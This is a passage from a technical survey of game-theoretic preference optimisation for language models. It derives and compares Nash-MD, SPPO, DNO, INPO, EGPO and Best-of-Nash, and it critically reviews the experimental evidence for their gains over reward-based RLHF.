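P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of response y against the current policy, η is the step size, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. In the 2/3 cycle, suppose the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C wins 54.2% of its comparisons with this policy, A wins 50% and B wins 45.8%. One step with η = 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.500 for A, 0.240 for B and 0.261 for C.

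That is a small move in a sensible direction. But as C becomes common, B starts to win because it beats C, and once B is common, A starts to win. A full cycle takes more than 60 steps at η = 1 but, as the table shows, about ten at η = 10. The worst win rate is the policy's win rate against the single answer that does best against it.

| Step | Latest policy (A / B / C) | Its worst win rate | Average of all policies so far | Its worst win rate |
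|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 45.8% | 50 / 25 / 25 | 45.8% |
| 3 | 13 / 16 / 70 | 40.5% | 36 / 17 / 47 | 47.0% |
| 6 | 5 / 88 / 7 | 36.5% | 22 / 38 / 40 | 47.0% |
| 10 | 95 / 4 / 1 | 34.7% | 36 / 38 / 26 | 47.9% |

Every policy in this sequence beats the one before it, but the policy at step 10 wins only 42% of its comparisons with the policy at step 3. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would see steady improvement even as the model became easier to beat.

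The circles also widen. Let u be the uniform policy, which is the equilibrium here. Every policy wins exactly half its comparisons with u, so the win rates cancel when the logarithm of the update is averaged over u, leaving

KL(u ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(u ‖ π_t) + log Z_t.

Z_t is the average of an exponential whose exponent averages zero, so it is at least 1, and above 1 whenever some answer has an advantage. A smaller step slows the drift away from equilibrium but doesn't reverse it.

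The average of the policies behaves much better. With suitably small steps, its shortfall from a 50% win rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Over those steps, the updates change the log-odds between two responses by ηT times the difference in their win rates against the average policy. If one response kept a fixed advantage over the average, its log-odds would grow in proportion to T, and the policy would soon produce almost nothing else. In a cycle, another response would then start winning.

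To use the average policy, a developer has to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response. That doesn't slow down generation, but storing 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) therefore treats last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium, as a requirement for language models.

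### Nash-MD

The KL penalty helps, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy μ at every step. Several algorithms can then be written in one form:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ opponent)).

In regularised self-play, the opponent is the current policy π_t. Munos and colleagues change the opponent in their algorithm, Nash-MD (the MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods it belongs to). One step goes as follows:

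1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy geometrically: π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each response by exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t^μ)) and normalise.

On the cycle, with a uniform μ, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the starting policy of 50% A, 25% B and 25% C becomes a mixture of 48.3%, 25.9% and 25.9%. C still has the highest win rate against this mixture, and the new policy is 48.3% A, 24.9% B and 26.8% C. Simple self-play left A at 50%.

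The convergence proof rests on one inequality. If π* is the regularised Nash policy, then

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η · [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η².

The bracket is never positive, because π* gets at least one half against any opponent in the regularised game. What remains is a contraction by the factor 1 − ητ and an error of 2η² from taking a step of finite size. If the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), the contraction wins, and after T steps

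KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 exact steps at τ = 0.1, and after 1.25 million at τ = 0.008, the value used in the summarisation experiments. These are worst-case numbers, and real runs may converge much sooner, but nobody trains a language model for a million exact updates, each of which requires every response's true win rate.

Changing the opponent matters more for the proof than for the behaviour on this example. Near the equilibrium of the cycle, with τ = 0.1 and η = 1, one step of regularised self-play shrinks the policy's deviation by 9.5%, and one step of Nash-MD by 9.6%. With τ = 0.008 and η = 2, both methods move the policy away from the equilibrium. This fits the claim in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that the final policy converges only if the updates are carefully conservative.

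Nash-MD has the advantage that its convergence bound doesn't depend on how unlikely the rarest response is. Munos and colleagues point out that regularised self-play also has a proof of last-iterate convergence, but the speed of that convergence depends on the smallest probability that μ gives to any response it can write. This probability can be tiny, since a 100-token response has a probability of about 10^−30 if μ gives each token a probability of one half.

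#### From exact steps to a neural network

Nobody can calculate the exact update for a language model, so Munos and colleagues follow a gradient estimated from samples. For each prompt, the policy writes y, an opponent π' writes y', and training changes the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y|x) · (P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))).

If y wins, the update makes y more likely, unless the policy already generates it far more often than μ does. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. P can come from a preference model, or a person can compare the two responses during training, in which case a 1 or a 0 replaces P.

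The opponent is a geometric mixture that gives weight β to the reference policy μ and 1 − β to the current policy. The developer sets β separately from τ. At β = 0 the policy trains against itself, which is self-play, and at β = 1 it trains to beat μ.

A fixed β between 0 and 1 changes where training settles, as well as the path it takes. Training settles on the best penalised reply to the mixture of the policy and μ, rather than on the Nash policy, which is the best penalised reply to itself. In the 41/10/49 population, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ, the Nash policy produces A, B and C 45%, 50% and 5% of the time. With β = 0.25, training settles at 42%, 53% and 5%, part of the way to IPO's 21%, 73% and 5%. In the theory, shrinking the step size avoids this bias because it also shrinks the weight on μ in the mixture.

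Sampling from the mixture needs another approximation. A language model writes one token at a time, and the correct probability of the first token depends on every possible continuation. Munos and colleagues mix the two models' next-token probabilities at each position instead:

log π̃(next token) = (1 − β) log π(next token) + β log μ(next token) + constant.

The two mixtures can differ noticeably. Suppose the current and reference policies both open with "Yes" or "No" equally often and always stop after "Yes". After "No", the current policy gives reason 1 in 90% of cases and reason 2 in 10%, and the reference policy does the reverse. At β = 0.5, the true mixture opens with "No" only 37.5% of the time, because the two policies assign different probabilities to the reasons that follow. The token-by-token version doesn't account for later tokens when it mixes the probabilities of the first,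 so it opens with "No" 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference on training to future work.

They also tried an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters, which requires one extra copy of the network. A network with averaged parameters does not generally produce the average of the original networks' output probabilities, so the guarantee for average policies does not carry over.

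### Learning the update from samples

Most later methods keep the current policy as the opponent and try to compute the update more efficiently. In self-play preference optimization (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, the policy writes K responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average win probability against the other K − 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then trains the policy to increase that reward. SPO's guarantee applies to the average policy.

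Batch win rates are noisy. On the cycle, with A at 50%, C's true win rate is 54.2%. An estimate from four opponents has a standard error of about 7 points, even if the preference model gives the correct probability for every pair, so C's 4-point advantage only becomes visible over many batches.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace reinforcement learning with regression. (Their method is called SPPO, and they developed it independently of SPO.) Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update turns it into an equation for each response, and SPPO trains the network to satisfy it by minimising

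(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])².

This drops the logarithm of the normalising constant, which is close to zero when η is small but not when η is large. Suppose a policy produces two answers equally often and one always beats the other, so that their win rates against the policy are 75% and 25%. At η = 10, the loss is set up to multiply the better answer's probability by e^2.5, which would raise it from 0.5 to about 6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the network ends up at a compromise between the targets for the two answers.

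Comparing pairs of responses removes the constant exactly. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses two gaps for each pair:

- Δ = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t), the gap between the responses' win rates.
- D = (1/η) · [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))], the gap implied by the new policy.

The loss is the cross-entropy −σ(Δ) log σ(D) − σ(−Δ) log σ(−D), which is lowest when D equals Δ, as the multiplicative-weights update requires. Wu and colleagues object that such losses control only relative probabilities. A network can widen the gap between two responses by making the worse one much less likely, even if the better one also becomes slightly less likely. SPPO instead gives each response its own target.

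SPPO and DNO both need estimates of win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this with a loss that needs only one judgment per pair. Their method, INPO, minimises

(h(y_w) − h(y_l) − η/2)², where h(y) = log π(y) − ητ log μ(y) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(y).

This is the IPO loss with a geometric mixture of μ and π_t as its reference. As in IPO, single judgments average out to win rates, so the regularised self-play update exactly minimises the loss when the pairs are sampled at random from the current policy. The INPO loss therefore keeps the policy anchored to the original model, unlike the SPPO and DNO losses.

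INPO's guarantees are less clear. The first version of the paper proves a bound of order 1/√T for the average policy, but the algorithm outputs the last policy, a choice that Zhang and colleagues say better matches practice. In a later comparison, in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) credit INPO with last-iterate convergence, provided that no policy during training moves too far from μ, but they add that nobody has verified this condition. INPO's derivation also assumes two random responses, whereas in the experiments Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst.

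Online IPO, from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, makes a smaller change to IPO. It keeps μ as the reference and 1/(2τ) as the target, but draws both responses from the policy being trained. As noted earlier, a policy that is IPO's optimum against its own samples is the regularised Nash policy. Training can therefore stop at that policy, but this doesn't prove that it will get there. A variant, IPO-MD, draws the responses from Nash-MD's mixture instead.

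### Looking one step ahead

Self-play overshoots because it answers the current policy, which the update then replaces. The extragradient method, a much older idea from optimisation, takes a trial step first. It measures which responses win against the trial policy, returns to the starting point and takes the real step using those win rates. EGPO applies this to the regularised preference game:

- Trial step: π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).
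- Real step: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})).

On the cycle, the extragradient method works even without a penalty. The starting policy of 50%, 25% and 25% has a divergence of 0.057 from the equilibrium. One self-play step at η = 10 raises it to 0.100, while one extragradient step lowers it to 0.045. B is a better reply to the trial policy than to the starting policy, so the real step moves less probability away from B than the self-play step does.

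For exact updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that KL(π* ‖ π_T) is at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value. This rate is exponential, while Nash-MD's is 1/T, but the proof requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 0.1, the largest allowed η and a starting divergence of 1, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 160 steps for three responses, 9,200 for 200, and 46 million for a million. Nash-MD's bound reaches 0.1 after 8,000 steps for any n. The older Nash-MD bound is therefore stronger for language models, which have a very large number of possible responses, though both bounds require far more steps than a real training run.

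EGPO's theory covers noisy win rates, and the noise adds a constant to the bound. If each win rate comes from a single yes-or-no judgment, this constant is large, about 22 for three responses at τ = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 220 judgments per response at every step.

Zhou and colleagues' more practical contribution is a way to take these steps with ordinary gradients. INPO, SPPO and DNO define each new policy as the minimum of a loss, so a faithful version would have to train to convergence at every step. EGPO needs only one gradient step on

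(log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y')/μ(y')) − [I(y, y'') − I(y', y'')]/τ)².

I(y, y'') is 1 if the judge prefers y to y'' and 0 otherwise. The current policy generates y'' for the trial step, and the trial policy generates it for the real step. The other two responses should come from a uniform distribution over all responses, but almost all of those are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled them from the current policy at a high temperature, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

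In small simulations with exact updates and identical step sizes, EGPO had its largest advantage when the penalty was weakest, at τ = 0.01. With larger penalties, regularised self-play did about as well, although its usual guarantee covers only the average policy. Nash-MD levelled off at some distance from the equilibrium, as its bound allows when the step size doesn't shrink.

Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step by using the change in win rates since the previous step to predict the next win rates. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* proves an exponential last-iterate convergence rate for optimistic multiplicative weights with no KL penalty, and without the exponentially bad constants of earlier proofs. The proof requires that some equilibrium give every response a positive probability. The 2/3 cycle meets this condition.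 The condition fails if the model can also write a fourth answer that loses to the other three, as a language model always can, because an equilibrium never uses an answer that wins less than half the time against it.

All these methods learn only from sampled responses. If a policy writes an excellent answer once in 100,000 attempts, five samples in each of three rounds have a 0.015% chance of including it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training therefore needs deliberate exploration. One version of its algorithm has a total shortfall, or regret, that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but this result assumes that the algorithm can carry out certain extra computations. The version meant for language models uses a simpler surrogate.

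The table compares the main methods. "Average" means that the guarantee covers the average of all policies, so using it requires every checkpoint.

| Method | Opponent | What training uses | Other policies in memory | Guarantee with exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Other samples in the batch | Share of comparisons won, as a reward | None for the game itself | Average |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current policy and μ | Win probability, through a policy gradient | μ | Last policy: KL ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) |
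| SPPO | Previous policy | Win rate of each response | Previous policy | Average |
| DNO | Previous policy | Gap between two win rates | Previous policy | Average |
| INPO | Previous policy | One judgment per pair | Previous policy and μ | Average; last policy under an unverified condition |
| Online IPO | Current policy | One judgment per pair | μ | Nash policy is a stopping point; no rate |
| EGPO | Trial policy | Two judgments per three responses | μ and a copy of the current policy | Last policy: KL shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per step |

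### What happens to DNO in practice

The exact DNO update needs the win rate of every response against the current policy, so Rosset and colleagues also proposed a practical version. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version from its published description and listed where it differs from the theory.

In the main runs, the model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o rated each of the six from 0 to 6 in a single query. Responses rated 5 or more became winners, and each was paired with losers rated at least two points lower, or at least one point lower when the model's own response beat GPT-4o's. The model trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference. Each of the three rounds used new prompts, and later rounds also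 reused a few pairs from earlier ones.

Training here uses ratings instead of win rates, mainly because they require fewer queries. Comparing six responses in pairs takes 15 judgments, or about 960,000 for the 63,967 prompts, while rating them together takes one query per prompt. But pairs taken from one judge's ratings can't form a cycle, so the method trains on data with no cycles within a prompt, even though it was designed for cyclic preferences. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences.

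The loss also changes, from one with a target weight of σ(Δ) to the DPO loss, which treats the target as 1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and σ(Δ) is at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify the change by multiplying the win rates by a constant and adjusting the coefficient of the log-ratios to match, which leaves the ideal update unchanged. Keeping only pairs with a large gap then brings the target closer to 1.

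This approximation is rough, as the size of the implied step shows. A target of 0.99 requires a rescaled gap of 4.6. Tsai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, so the matching update would multiply the odds between the two responses by e^46. In practice, one pass over the data ends long before the policy moves that far, and the amount of training, which is not part of the theory, determines how far it moves. A two-point gap on a rating scale also doesn't correspond to a fixed gap in win rate. The researchers suggest varying the coefficient to test the scaling argument, but did not do so.

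The output is a single checkpoint, but the guarantee covers the average of all the checkpoints. Tsai and colleagues never evaluated that average. Doing so would have been easy, because there were only three rounds and each trained a small set of add-on weights instead of the whole network. With so few rounds, though, one could infer little about either policy from the guarantee.

The resulting method is DPO repeated on fresh samples, with answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o, mixed in. GPT-4o's response won in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round. Training on those pairs teaches the model to imitate GPT-4o where GPT-4o preferred its own response, and the preference game has no counterpart to this imitation.

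### How close this is to repeated RLHF

Repeated DPO has more in common with self-play than its Bradley-Terry loss suggests. Suppose a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward r_t to comparisons between random samples from the current policy. As shown earlier, an unrestricted reward then matches each response's win rate against that policy, and so ranks responses by how often they beat it. When the gaps are small, σ(s) is close to 1/2 + s/4, and matching the win rates requires

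r_t(y) ≈ 4 · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] + constant.

Training on this reward with a KL penalty of weight λ on distance from π_t gives a new policy proportional to π_t(y) · exp(r_t(y)/λ). This is approximately a multiplicative-weights step of size 4/λ. On the cycle, with A at 50%, the fitted rewards are 0, −0.17 and +0.17. With λ = 4, the new probabilities are 0.500, 0.240 and 0.261, the same as after the first self-play step to three decimal places.

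A developer who repeats reward-model RLHF or DPO, collecting new comparisons and resetting the reference each round, is already approximately playing the preference game, provided the compared pairs are drawn at random from the current policy. The average of the resulting policies tends towards the equilibrium, but the latest policy can cycle from round to round.

Resetting the reference also weakens the penalty. If Bradley-Terry holds, the reward gaps are the same in every round, so T rounds with weight λ give the same policy as one round with weight λ/T. For example, three rounds with a weight of 0.1 are equivalent to one with a weight of about 0.033. INPO, Nash-MD and EGPO avoid this by keeping μ in every update.

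The approximation fails when preferences are nearly certain. Suppose the policy writes two answers equally often and every judge prefers the same one. A self-play step with η = 1 raises the better answer's share from 50% to 62%. Refitting a Bradley-Terry reward instead pushes the reward gap between the two answers towards infinity, so if training reaches its optimum, the policy stops writing the worse answer after one round.

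## Do models trained this way do better than reward-trained ones?

Models trained on pairwise preferences usually beat the models they started from by a wide margin. In several experiments they also score higher than reward-trained models, but most of these experiments change several things at once. Repeated DPO on fresh samples is already close to playing the preference game, so a fair test must also give the reward-trained model fresh samples, the same judge, the same access to a stronger model's answers, and as much tuning. Two teams changed little besides the preference model, and their gains were between 1 and 4 points.

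### The first test, on summaries

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Every model began from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. The RLHF baseline used a reward model, and the others used a pairwise preference model of the same size trained on the same 92,820 human comparisons. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then compared each pair of trained models 2,000 times, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

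The Nash-MD runs train the model against a mixture of itself and the starting model. The starting model's weight in that mixture, β, ranges across runs from 0 (self-play) to 1 (training only to beat the starting model).

| Model | Win rate against RLHF | Lowest win rate against any other model tested |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| β = 0.125 | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| β = 0.25 | 51.9% | 42.5% |
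| β = 0.375 | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| β = 0.625 | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| β = 0.75 | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| β = 1 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | – | 40.2% |

A Nash policy is meant to do well against its strongest opponent, and the last column comes closest of any measurement in these experiments to testing that. The run with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other models, including RLHF. This is the best result for equilibrium training in this experiment, but a few caveats weaken it.

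The win rates fall from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rise to 56.1% as β increases in small steps. Sampling error is too small to explain this easily, so repeating a training run with a different random seed would probably move its result by several points. The table also compares the best of a dozen Nash variants with a single RLHF model. Four more variants, which used moving averages of past parameters, are missing from the table and won between 32.0% and 51.0% of their comparisons with RLHF. Munos and colleagues say a fair comparison is difficult because the two approaches rely on different learned models, whose quality may differ. On test data, the preference model agreed with human choices about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. The paper presents the experiment as an illustration of the method, not as proof that it is better.

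The 14.8% for β = 1 is probably weak evidence against training a model to beat a fixed opponent, because that run's training most likely stalled. Munos and colleagues suggest instead that the run overfitted to the starting model and exploited the preference model's errors. But they also scored every model against the starting model, using the training preference model and subtracting the KL penalty. The β = 1 run was supposed to maximise this score, yet it reached only 93.3%. Self-play and the β = 0.125 run had different training objectives but reached 98.1% and 98.6%.

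There is no clear sign of cycles between these policies, because every cycle in the full table includes at least one pair so close to even that sampling error could reverse it. Cycles between individual summaries may still exist, but the β = 0.125 model's win didn't depend on a rock-paper-scissors pattern among its rivals.

### Scores on AlpacaEval

Later papers mostly report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the fixed baseline. AI judges tend to prefer long answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

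| Method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Did training include a stronger model's answers? | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters | No | 28.5% |
| DNO | Orca 2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B | GPT-4 Turbo's ratings | Yes | 33% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on example answers | An open-weight pairwise preference model | No | 42.6% |

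The table can't be used to rank the algorithms, because the starting model and the source of preferences change in every row. It also doesn't show that high scores depend on pairwise preferences. Tsai and colleagues cite a result of 44.7% for SimPO, a relative of DPO that assumes one score per response. This puts a score-based method about level with the best of the three, but it doesn't establish that SimPO is better than INPO, because SimPO started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training.

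DNO's original experiments included a direct comparison. After three rounds, DNO won 25.0% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before length control, while DPO on a fixed dataset won 18.2%. But DNO also trained on fresh samples from the model, so the comparison doesn't show that the preference game caused the difference.

A more basic problem with using AlpacaEval to test equilibrium training is that it measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent. A perfectly trained Nash policy can do worse than a reward-trained one by that measure, as it did with the 41/10/49 population, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model is closer to the equilibrium.

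The benchmark also uses a single AI judge instead of a population of people. Because the judge gives only one verdict per pair, handling disagreement between people well would do little to raise a method's score.

### What the gains from DNO depend on

The re-implementation of DNO by Tsai and colleagues is the most informative study of a single method, because they removed DNO's parts one at a time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4o rated answers and supplied extra ones during training. It also wrote the answers that the trained model's were compared with on AlpacaEval, and judged the results.

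They ran the full procedure in two configurations and made most of the changes in the second. The "offline DPO" row is ordinary DPO trained only on UltraFeedback's existing answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, main run | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
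| DNO, second configuration | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Second configuration, three samples per prompt instead of five | 46.0% | 41.4% | 2,700 |
| Second configuration, no GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Second configuration, GPT-4o's answer always marked as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |

DNO's main run beats offline DPO by 8.3 points. The practical version of DNO also uses the DPO loss, so the comparison is between two ways of collecting data for DPO. DNO refreshes the data three times and adds answers from GPT-4o. Its pairs are based on ratings and contain no cycles within a prompt, so cyclic preferences can't explain the gain.

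GPT-4o's answers seem to matter most. Without them, the length-controlled win rate falls from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO. By these figures, more than half of the gain over the starting model depends on a stronger model's answers, which are separate from the preference game. Tsai and colleagues warn that the comparison with offline DPO is not controlled, since the two runs used different data and amounts of training.

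Removing GPT-4o's answers, however, lowered the raw win rate by only 0.9 points, and raised it by 1.9 against an older version of GPT-4. So the loss appears only after the correction for length, and that correction gives odd results here. The run without GPT-4o's answers and the run with three samples per prompt differ by half a point in raw win rate and 52 characters in average length, but by 9 points in length-controlled win rate. This is possible because the regression uses the length of each answer, not just the average. The gap still suggests caution about any conclusion that rests on the length-controlled win rate alone, including the conclusion that the teacher's answers are essential.

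Fresh samples probably help as well. The length-controlled win rate rose from 39.0% after DNO's first round to 41.6% after the second and 45.3% after the third. Tsai and colleagues also cite research that attributes the advantage of online over offline training mainly to sampling from the current model. In other research they cite, refreshing the samples only every few updates worked about as well as doing so continuously. Their own experiments don't isolate this effect because they don't include offline DPO trained on the pairs from DNO's first round for as many steps as DNO took in all three.

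Offline DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 66.4% against the older GPT-4, higher than DNO's in its first two rounds (61.4% and 64.9%). DNO did better only in the third round, with 70.2%.

#### One judge in four roles

GPT-4o helped train the model and then judged whether its answers were better than GPT-4o's own. Language models tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own, and a model that learns from GPT-4o's answers will probably come to write like GPT-4o. Some of the gain may therefore come from this resemblance rather than from better answers.

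Replacing GPT-4o as the rater is a partial check. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the answers, the length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 40.1%, compared with 45.3% when GPT-4o rated them. The raw win rate hardly changed (47.5% compared with 48.3%). The lower length-controlled rate could reflect worse ratings or a rater that resembles the judge less. The check can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o remained the judge on AlpacaEval, and Tsai and colleagues did not record which model supplied the extra answers in these runs.

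Answer length is a bigger concern for the other model in the study, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. DNO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 6.8% to 18.4%, while offline DPO reached only 7.1%. Over the same three rounds of DNO, the model's average answer grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506. Nobody has checked whether the length correction works for answers five times as long as the originals.

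#### How much an implementation matters

All of these results come from single runs, and small choices had large effects. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates for each method, and win rates against the older GPT-4 differed by 5 to 10 points between them. They also ran DNO with the same rating margin as the second configuration, but in separate training scripts with at most 2,000 training steps per round. This run got a length-controlled win rate of 37.7%, compared with 43.9% for the second configuration. That gap is nearly as large as the effect of removing GPT-4o's answers.

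Their versions of SPPO and online DPO both finished below the starting model, at 31.3% and 29.9%. They draw no conclusions from this because they barely tuned either method. Readers should be equally cautious when a paper that proposes an equilibrium method reports a weak result for a reward-based baseline.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained with DNO also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (45.3% to 41.4%). SimPO had already put Llama 3 8B more than 10 points above the 70B version on AlpacaEval, so a small model can apparently beat a much bigger one on this benchmark with either type of training.

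### Changing only the preference model

Huang and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They used SPPO for every version and took its win probabilities from a Bradley-Terry reward, the GPM, or their own score-plus-vector model. They trained each version on fresh samples from its own policy, with no answers from a teacher.

They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These are the win rates after three rounds, with preference models built from Gemma-2B:

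| Preference model | Training method | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | SPPO | 40.9% |
| GPM | SPPO | 42.1% |
| Score plus vector | SPPO | About 43.6% |
| Score plus vector | DSPPO | 46.8% |

(The 43.6% follows from the statement that the last row is 3.2 points above the best of the others.)

The headline gap between 46.8% and 40.9% reflects changes in both the training method and the preference model. With SPPO as the training method throughout, replacing the Bradley-Terry reward with the GPM adds 1.2 points, and adding a score to the vector brings the total gain to about 2.7 points. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so repeated runs are needed to confirm either difference.

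The remaining 3.2 points come from the new training method, dynamic self-play preference optimization (DSPPO), and its formula gives a hint about where they come from. From round to round, DSPPO changes the weights of the preference model's two parts, the difference of scores s_T and the cyclic part s_C:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · s_T + (1 − λ/√t) · s_C.

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. If t counts the training rounds, the weights are as follows.

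| Round | Weight on the score | Weight on the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

In the first round, the policy trains on an ordinary score with every gap doubled, and the cyclic part has no influence. Even in the third round, the cyclic part has only about a quarter as much weight as the score. The method with the best result therefore gives little weight to the part of the preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can't represent.

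Its advantage may instead come from the larger score gaps. Doubling a gap of 1 raises the predicted win probability from 73% to 88%, which makes the differences between responses clearer and the policy updates larger. Running SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward whose scores are scaled up the same way would test this. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to learning a stable overall ranking before the finer cyclic patterns. Three rounds are too few to tell these explanations apart.

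The preference model's accuracy doesn't seem to explain the gains either. The version built from Llama 3.1 8B was about 13 points more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the one built from Gemma-2B, but the policy trained against it peaked at 45.5% on Arena-Hard, slightly below the 46.8% for the policy trained against the Gemma version. If 13 points of accuracy didn't visibly improve the policy, the extra point or so from the vector is unlikely to have made much difference.

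Gemma-2-9B-it, a stronger model, also improved when trained against the preference models built from Gemma-2B. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 38.4% before training, 48.8% after SPPO with a Bradley-Terry reward, and 52.2% after DSPPO with the score-plus-vector model. Training with the Bradley-Terry reward was therefore enough for 10.4 of the 13.8 points gained. The other 3.4 points came with changes to both the preference model and the training method, so this comparison again can't separate their effects.

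### Choosing among samples instead of training

A developer can also apply the preference game to answers that a model has already written, which avoids the instability of training. Hosseini and colleagues call their method Best-of-Nash. For each prompt:

1. The model writes N answers.
2. A pairwise preference model compares every pair of them.
3. A linear program finds the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the N answers.
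4. The system draws its answer from that equilibrium.

If one of the N answers beats all the others, Best-of-Nash returns it. The usual alternative, best-of-N, scores every answer with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the two by training a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the same pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests. Each method then chose one of 128 answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had generated for each prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the chosen answer with the one that people had preferred in the dataset. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as half a win.

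| How the answer was chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 47.0% |
| Highest Bradley-Terry reward | 64.0% |
| Best-of-Nash | 68.0% |

The 4-point advantage is the best evidence here that pairwise preferences can do better than scores when nearly everything else is equal, but it is small. The paper's main experiments used 100 prompts per dataset, and if this one did too, the advantage equals four prompts changing from a loss to a win. The pairwise method also used far more computation, with 8,128 comparisons per prompt instead of 128 scores.

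#### Does the equilibrium matter?

Best-of-Nash differs from best-of-N in both its preference model and its rule for choosing an answer. To separate the two, Hosseini and colleagues ran a further experiment that held the pairwise preference model fixed and replaced the equilibrium with a much simpler rule, choosing the answer with the highest Borda score among the 64.

| Dataset | Random answer | Highest Borda score | Best-of-Nash |
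|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general requests) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The Borda rule gets between 88% and 96% of the improvement, and the remaining 1 to 3 points are too small to measure reliably with 100 prompts. For a developer choosing a method today, the equilibrium adds little on these three datasets. Hosseini and colleagues make the fair theoretical point that the equilibrium isn't redundant, because the two rules agree only where one answer beats all the others, and the Borda rule has no guarantee elsewhere.

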